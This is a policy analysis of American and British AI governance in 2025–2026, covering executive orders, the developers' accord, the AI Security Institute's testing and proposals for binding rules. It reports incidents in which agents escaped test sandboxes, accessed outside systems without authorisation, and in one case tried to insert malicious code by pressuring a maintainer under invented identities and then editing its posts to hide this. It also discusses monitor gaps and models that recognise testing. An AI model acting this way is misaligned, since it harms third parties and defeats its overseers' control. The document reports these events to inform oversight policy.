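The closest American equivalent to a national AI strategy is *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), which the Trump administration released that July. It is mainly about winning a race with China and treats regulation largely as an obstacle. Within a year the same administration had forced one company to withdraw two models and asked another to delay a third. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the shift partly to evidence that advanced models were getting around the limits programmers had set. Another cause was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in computer code that attackers could have used it to break into sensitive systems.

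The measures that followed consist of presidential orders, requests to companies and a voluntary accord. They are backed by older legal powers rather than a new statute.

### The 2025 Action Plan

The White House wrote in the plan that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new national security risks, such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to test frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers. It reasoned that American models lead the field, so a danger found in one of them shows what a rival state will soon have. CAISI would also examine foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave.

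The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes models hard to rely on where lives are at stake. It therefore proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research. The programme would cover interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model's behaviour within limits) and robustness (resistance to deliberate attempts to make it fail).

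The plan builds its incident response on the teams that already deal with cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, would add AI to its standard instructions for handling incidents. The Department of Homeland Security would run a centre where companies in critical sectors share information about AI security threats.

No passage describes a model that acts against its operators. The research on control comes closest, but the concern there is that an unpredictable system is of little use to a soldier. Evaluators are to look for malicious behaviour, but of a kind that a foreign developer might have planted. China's TC260 had written about AI copying itself and seeking power ten months earlier. Research on control still helps, because a method that keeps a model within limits for a soldier's sake would also restrain one trying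 to get out of a sandbox.

The plan does not bind anyone outside government. On the day of publication, Bullock (2025) welcomed the passage on evaluation in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, but noted that the plan's value would depend on the orders and agency actions that followed.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is the American AI safety institute. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within NIST, the national standards agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised it and removed "safety" from its name. According to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026), Lutnick told CAISI to act as industry's main contact in government for AI testing and to run unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

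CAISI's testing is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have followed, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The think tank favorably cites a proposal that developers share any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, and this would need no new law. It objects to a stronger system because, it argues, every later administration would inherit the power to hold up a release and would sooner or later use it for political ends.

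### The June 2026 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a procedure that works as follows:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, consults other officials and decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".
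3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building falls into that category.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can fix their weaknesses early.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump pulled that draft hours before the signing ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their competition with China.

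Officials had earlier compared the idea to the approval of new drugs, but the final text rules that out. Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises requiring developers to obtain a licence, clearance or permit before releasing a model.

CAISI has only a supporting role. The Commerce Department joins consultations through NIST, but the NSA makes the key decision. This arrangement is defensible because the NSA knows far more about breaking into computers than a standards agency does and can test against secret techniques. But outside researchers cannot check a classified benchmark, and developers cannot know the threshold in advance unless the government tells them.

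The benchmark also measures only ability, not whether a model tends to attack without being asked. The two are related, because an agent without hacking skills is unlikely to break out of a sandbox, but two equally skilled models may differ in whether they stay within their limits. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen considers the definition of a covered model the most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out, because frontier systems pursue goals, are increasingly autonomous and do not behave the same way every time.

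The order has gaps even if the definition is good. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find a problem. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would be an attractive target. The order also misses models that a company keeps for its own research, like the one behind the July break-in, because they have no planned release from which to count back 30 days.

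Two other parts of the order deal with cyberattacks. One creates a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The other directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The prosecution directive does little about an attack that nobody intended, because the main federal hacking statute generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally.

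### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls, an old legal power to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to check every customer's nationality. Anthropic restored access to the models on July 1.

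The next case involved no publicly known legal compulsion. On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 as a preview limited to a small group of partners, which it said the government had requested. It had told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the restriction "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

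### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public may have it. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime. When OpenAI received its own request, it knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. A company in that position may call its agreement voluntary, but it has seen the consequences of refusing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), his later piece in Lawfare, a journal of national security law, focuses on how much about the system remains unknown.

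Conner's larger concern is abuse. With no published rules, an administration could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election, and nobody outside would know. He allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he wants a law that lets the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

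The administration denies this. It points to the disclaimer in the order, and the White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The administration has a reasonable case. Export controls are meant for technology that could endanger national security, and a model that can find flaws in critical software is an obvious candidate. The restriction on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. OpenAI agreed to a request, and governments routinely make requests of companies. A commentary in Just Security, a law journal, adds that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose permits without a plausible basis in statute.

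Conner's argument is the stronger one for June and July. A developer asked for permission, waited and received it, as an applicant for a licence would. The courts also offer limited protection, because a company that complies with a request has nothing to challenge. But the evidence covers only two companies over about four weeks, and it does not establish that every later model has needed approval. There is some evidence that developers can still refuse. In early December the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, according to a *New York Times* report that Digg summarised. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings, but they did not announce a pause.

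Critics disagree about the remedy. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political risk firm Stratfor, warns that limits on releases could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. Another commentary in Just Security argues that the order was a sound basis for policy, but that the administration undermined it by leaving it voluntary. An informal system has some of both problems, since companies face unpredictable delays and the public has no assurance that anyone tested a given model.

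### Testing the AI that government uses

The rules are firmer where the government is the customer. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on June 5, covers AI in the armed forces, the intelligence services and other agencies with a national security role. Its main purpose is to speed up adoption, but it also requires agencies to test systems and make sure they are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A system is controllable if people can monitor what it does and correct it when necessary.

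Officials had 120 days to draw up standard testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risks, and 90 days to plan for more computing power, including a test range where agencies can try out AI for national security tasks. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* sums up the standard as a system that officials test before use, monitor while it runs and can cut off as soon as it goes wrong.

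Unusually, the memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The requirement follows a dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic wanted to keep its Claude models from being used to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". From the Pentagon's perspective, this makes sense, because a commander cannot plan an operation around software that a supplier might switch off halfway through.

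It also removes the developer's power to shut down its own agents, a safeguard that OpenAI used in July. If an agent misbehaves on a military network under these contracts, officials must notice the problem and act, because the developer cannot step in on its own. That may work well if officials have good monitoring and trained staff, but it will work badly if only the company's staff understand the model's odd behaviour.

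The memorandum's definition of incident response poses a smaller difficulty. It covers degraded performance, data loss and leaks, whether accidental or deliberate. An agent that finishes its task with a password it had no right to use has not performed poorly, so whoever writes the detailed guidance will have to decide whether that counts as an incident. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, makes a more basic objection in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), arguing that the memorandum only pays lip service to constitutional rights and privacy.

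### The accord with six developers

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so in American documents since then the phrase does not necessarily mean a system that surpasses people.

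*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (how far they act as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

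The first layer contains the most direct American language on autonomous attacks. Under it, the companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this to a series of disclosures by three signatories, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Because the accord applies during training, it covers models that a company never intends to release, which the June order does not cover.

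The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed to some after a meeting on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company must have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then. There is no deadline for auditors to finish an audit.

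The accord also sets no penalty. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) notes that the accord does not make clear what happens if a company fails to comply. Trump calls it morally binding and has said that AI companies should police themselves. As in financial auditing, companies choose and pay their own auditors, but the accord lacks the legal safeguards that apply to financial audits. A listed company must publish audited accounts, a public regulator inspects the auditors, and an executive who signs false figures can go to prison. The accord might acquire some legal force through American consumer law, which forbids companies to deceive customers and under which a broken public promise can be evidence of deception, but nobody has tested that for this accord.

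Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories, and neither is any foreign developer.

### The Super Intelligence Force and incident reports

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The task force's charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI.

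*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the task force's first case, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. In response, the task force's leaders warned developers that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. They also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, participants in the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

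Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of three vice chairs, is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, writes that developers have often disclosed break-outs weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

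On November 12 members of the task force discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. A hospital that admits to a breach may face lawsuits from its patients, so its lawyers tend to advise silence. Reports from both victims and AI developers are useful because neither group has the full picture. In July Hugging Face could see an intruder, but OpenAI had the records that explained who it was.

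However, a duty to report "AI-powered" attacks would be hard to apply, because victims see logins and stolen files but often cannot tell whether a person or an agent carried out the attack. It would be simpler to collect reports of all serious attacks and let specialists look for signs of an agent. The existing legal protection is also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that exchange information about threats, but when the task force met, the law was due to expire in December.

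### What the government has published

| Measure | Public | Withheld or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Action Plan, July 2025 | The whole text | Nothing known |
| Executive order, June 2 | The text of the order | The benchmark, the threshold and the finished voluntary framework |
| National security memorandum, June 5 | The main text | A classified annex; testing methods, which officials will publish only "where appropriate" |
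| Accord, September 29 | The text, the signatures and the December deadlines | Audit findings, which go to each company's board |
| Super Intelligence Force | Its leaders and brief accounts of meetings | The incident reporting system, which is still in preparation |

The framework is the most important omission. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to release it. Conner lists the questions this leaves unanswered, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether participating developers may still share their models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose institute depends on access to American models.

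Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, has sued to enforce a request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The administration was still refusing to release the information in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Publishing a test of hacking ability would help attackers, and developers could train models to do well or badly on it. Those reasons hardly apply to procedural details such as how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a company can appeal.

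### Proposals for binding rules

Some binding rules already exist at the state level. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to a state office. The Center for American Progress mentions two bills in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at national rules. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions two more, the Great American AI Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act.

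*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, is the most detailed proposal from industry. It would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would have a developer that had built a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

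The main argument for compulsion is competition. A company that spends an extra month on tests loses ground to one that does not, so even a cautious executive has reason to hurry unless the same rule applies to everyone. Evaluators inside the laboratory could examine internal models, which pre-release tests miss. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement. Current federal measures contain nothing comparable. The difficulties are practical. Someone would have to decide what counts as "much stronger" and make sure that engineers who use AI for most of their programming keep the new model out of the next project, and foreign developers would not have to wait.

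David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable. Large developers can afford assessments and resident evaluators, while the expense might put a new company out of business. Officials who lack expertise tend to rely on the biggest firms for it, and those firms then shape the rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which adds to the suspicion because companies that jointly propose limits on competition are usually not acting for their customers' benefit.

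But a company with a stake in a policy can still be right about it, and the policy's details matter more than the company's motive. A waiting period would fall mainly on whoever builds the strongest model, which makes it an odd request from a leading company trying to protect its lead. Congress could also exempt developers below a certain size. The charge of self-interest applies at least as well to the accord, in which six large companies agreed to meet regularly and set the standards for their own industry.

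Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI, which usually means AI that surpasses people, and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

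The best argument for a ban is that testing cannot do what the other proposals require. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and an evaluator who passes a dangerous system may not be able to correct the mistake. If nobody knows how to control a system more capable than its overseers, no inspection can show that it is safe to build, and it is sensible to stop before the dangerous abilities appear. A ban on listed traits also leaves less discretion to a president who might favour some companies over others.

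How long the ban would last depends largely on what is on the list. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. A ban that began by withdrawing everyday products would probably not last long. A ban in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so it would need an agreement with China, and none exists. In November Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would prohibit only recursive self-improvement, which Amodei would instead delay by two or three months.

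## United Kingdom: a state institute that tests models

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and British ministers have little power over them. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, belongs to an American company. Britain's influence comes mainly from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body that tests frontier models, sometimes before their public release. AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. Its work depends on the goodwill of developers and, as it learned in September 2026, of the White House.

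### From the 2021 strategy to the Action Plan

The National AI Strategy of 2021 was a ten-year plan for investment, skills and wider use of AI. In one short passage, the government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's but aims that do not match human ones. Such a statement was unusual in an official plan at the time, but Britain had no public body that could test a model for this risk.

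In 2023, the UK government hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and founded the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests AI models and the first of its kind.

The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 returned the focus to growth. Kyle, the technology secretary, presented it to Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* as part of a programme to grow the economy and rebuild public services. It is the closest thing Britain has to a current national AI strategy. When an MP asked for a nationwide strategy, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, pointed to the plan in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025). Narayan now attends cabinet as minister for AI.

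In February 2025 Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. His statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), presents reducing AI's risks as a condition for growth and ties the institute's work to national security. The institute concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime and did not take up questions about bias and free speech, but it continued its research on models that behave in ways nobody intended.

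Ministers use "loss of control" in a fairly mild sense. When an MP asked for the government's definition, Narayan's reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), began with models that behave in unintended or unforeseen ways and added that many experts think this could lead to loss of control. By October the government was describing the risk as autonomous systems evading human oversight. That description is much broader than the scenario Bengio and colleagues have in mind.

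### Which models the institute sees

AISI has roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and got models to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. The institute had tested more than 30 models by January 2026, a minister told MPs in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

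Companies that keep their models closed share them with AISI voluntarily, in some cases before release. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers also let AISI switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so its testers can measure what a model is able to do, which may be much more than an ordinary customer sees.

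AISI can test an open-weight model without permission, but it may have to wait until the developer has published the model, when a warning can no longer stop people from obtaining it. Models that a company keeps for its own research are the hardest for AISI to test, because it gets access only if the company offers it. The model that drove the July break-in at Hugging Face was one of these.

The institute cannot compel a developer to submit a model, correct a fault or delay a release. It can report its findings to the company and to ministers, and it can publish them. Companies have used these findings to strengthen their safeguards. Most have had good reasons to cooperate, since they receive free expert testing and some credit for accepting it.

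In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official told Politico that the White House did this "because they're American companies" and wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

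The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had since reversed its request (summarised in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The interruption was short, and the American position has some merit, because a model that can find flaws in American networks does less damage if Americans have already fixed them. But AISI lost its access through no fault of its own. The US government asked two companies to wait, and they had no reason under British law to refuse.

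### How the institute measures hacking ability

AISI expresses a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks as a length of time. Its researchers measure or estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a set, then run the model on the same tasks. They estimate the length of the longest task that the model completes 80% of the time, which is called its time horizon at 80% reliability.

A four-hour horizon means that the model can usually do a job that takes an expert four hours. The model may take more or less time than the expert, because the horizon measures the difficulty of the job. The tests also limit each model to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A model might do better with a higher limit.

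The horizon has been growing exponentially. In November 2025 AISI estimated that it doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and ministers round this to five. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

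Suppose the horizon starts at one hour. If it doubles every five months, it reaches two hours after five months, four hours after ten, and about 28 hours (2^(24/5)) after two years. A human expert would need three and a half working days for a task of that length. If the horizon doubled every eight months, the older rate, it would reach only eight hours, or one working day, after two years.

Both figures are extrapolations from what AISI calls a narrow set of tasks, and the doubling may not continue. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in the spring of 2026, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

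The AI Security Institute also runs simplified tests of abilities that an AI system would need to escape control, such as copying itself from one computer to another and speeding up AI research. In its December 2025 trends report, the institute found that models succeeded at hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

The institute tests longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In a joint American and British evaluation, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 completed the attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it in six and seven. NIST (2026) concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a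 company with a competent security team would be a harder target.

Open-weight models are catching up with closed ones in hacking ability. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, while earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten. In December the institute reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot, matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on the institute's new cyber ranges. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

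Moonshot cannot restrict access to an open model the way Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, which limits what any government gains by holding back a closed model. The government may get some months to repair its systems before a comparable model is free to download, but the delay is useful only if someone makes those repairs.

### The institute's own incident

On July 28, 2026, the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Researchers had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team discovered that in ten of those runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

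In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent had also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

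Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, or specifically told them not to. They had internet access so that they could download tools. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they thought the situation was fictional. If they did think it was fictional, the incident is weaker evidence that they were willing to deceive, though the effect on the maintainer was the same.

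AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no real-world harm from them, but the behaviour had begun on July 25, three days before the alert. General security monitoring detected it, as nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself. AISI has since begun adding real-time monitoring, stricter limits on internet access and checks that each task has an intended solution. It concedes that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on an alert person, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

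### Kimi K3 and a British sandbox

On August 6, the American research firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment that AISI had developed, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. Testers had been evaluating the model's defensive skills. The model found a configuration flaw and used it to reach the internet, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* notes that Kimi K3 did not break into anyone else's system, unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic models in that summer's other incidents.

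This was a smaller event than AISI's own incident in July, when agents used internet access that AISI had given them. Kimi K3 got through a barrier that should have stopped it, because of an ordinary mistake in setting up the environment. Other organisations also use AISI's test environments, so a mistake this easy to make could recur in laboratories that AISI does not run.

### The ministerial statement of September 7

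*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament (HCWS314), gave the government's account of the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. In each one, people set an agent a task and left it alone for hours or days. The agents got around technical controls and reached real systems, and in one case hundreds of them coordinated. Some also tried to get people to do things for them, such as uploading malicious code.

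Narayan then lists mitigating circumstances. All the incidents arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some environments were misconfigured, some tasks were impossible, and some models had been told they were in a simulation and continued to act as if they were. He concludes that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented all the incidents.

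That is probably right, but it is not entirely reassuring, because AISI is part of the government that publishes the good practice and still ran its test without the monitoring. Narayan also writes that the organisations affected had met their countries' cybersecurity standards. The people running the agents could have prevented the attacks, but meeting those standards did not keep the victims safe.

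According to the statement, the Defence Investment Plan provides £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a government team that can respond to incidents involving agents. Narayan does not say how much each receives. A further £210 million supports the cybersecurity of public services, and £90 million over three years goes to resilience in the wider economy. Most of this money is for ordinary cyber defence, which is useful against both human attackers and agents.

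The government relies on advice to guide how companies use agents. In August the NCSC urged companies to limit what agents can access, monitor what they do and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). This advice covers most of the guardrails a careful company would want and part of what it needs for traceability, but ignoring it does not break the law. Narayan promised to consider whether a forthcoming statutory code of practice should strengthen these protections.

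The NCSC is also developing Cyber Shield, a long-term national defence system in which AI agents would find and repair weaknesses and contain breaches. SecurityWeek describes it as working across government and other organisations. Agents with permission to alter many organisations' computers would need unusually good guardrails, and the NCSC itself has warned about agents with too much access.

### The October 12 package

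Narayan announced new measures at Imperial College London on October 12. The table combines the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) with Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026).

| Measure | Who leads | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Use frontier AI to find and fix weaknesses in government systems | Narayan, Security Minister Dan Jarvis and Cyber Minister Liz Lloyd | Urgent; follows two pilots |
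| Develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving agents | The digital and culture department, the NCSC and AISI | Work under way |
| Consider adding protection against AI risks, including loss of control, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Ministers, with Parliament, technical experts and operators | During the bill's passage |
| Work out how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses | The same | No date |
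| Strengthen defences against cyberattacks across government | Jarvis | National Cyber Action Plan, later scheduled for December 9 |
| Evaluate the latest frontier models | AISI | Under way |
| Support AI verification | No lead named | Details "in the coming months" |

Muncaster notes that many of the details were still undecided. The clearest funding is the £115 million from the defence plan, part of which pays for the response to agents. The November Budget later added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review.

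The first measure has the best supporting evidence. The two pilots helped identify and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses, and a central monitoring service has helped cut the average repair time from 50 days to eight. Faster repair matters a great deal if attackers' agents can find the same weaknesses within hours.

Reports of near misses could also be valuable. An agent that obtained an administrator's password but never used it would harm nobody, but its operator would learn where a guardrail had failed. Aviation regulators collect such reports because near misses are far more common than crashes. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that a reporting duty would depend on whom it covers and how it defines "frontier" and "incident". She added that organisations must monitor their agents as they run, because they cannot report incidents they have not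 noticed.

AI verification means checking a developer's claims about how it built and tested a system. It would be especially useful between countries, since a government that agrees to limit its developers will want evidence that other governments are doing the same.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the only measure in the package that could bind companies soon. It covers essential services such as health, energy and water, as well as data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computers. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face heavier fines. The bill mainly regulates organisations that an agent might attack. If an agent broke into a hospital, the hospital would have to report it, but the company running the agent might not have to.

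The bill might also help stop an agent. The version the government introduced in November 2025 would let ministers direct regulated organisations to act against threats to national security, which might include disconnecting a system. The bill does not regulate AI developers as such. Richard Wainwright of the identity company Okta wants the government to consider including kill switches. Judging by the October evidence, ministers had promised only to explore such changes. The bill had still not passed 28 months after the government first announced it in July 2024, long enough for more than five doublings at AISI's rate.

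### The Manchester Compact and the cabinet committee

Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave evidence on November 30 to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. He was more direct about this process, known as recursive self-improvement, than the ministers who had spoken in September and October.

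The warning drew on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before was a more immediate reason for concern, because its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI.

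Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out its four parts:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
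- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

The second and third parts are the most practical, because governments could write them into law with a deadline for reports and a right of access for inspectors. The first describes a result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee, as AISI's directors had just told the prime minister. The fourth is difficult because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. None of the four would directly slow recursive self-improvement, the danger that Burnham put first. Inspectors might notice that a company had handed its research over to AI, but the compact as described does not specify what they should do next.

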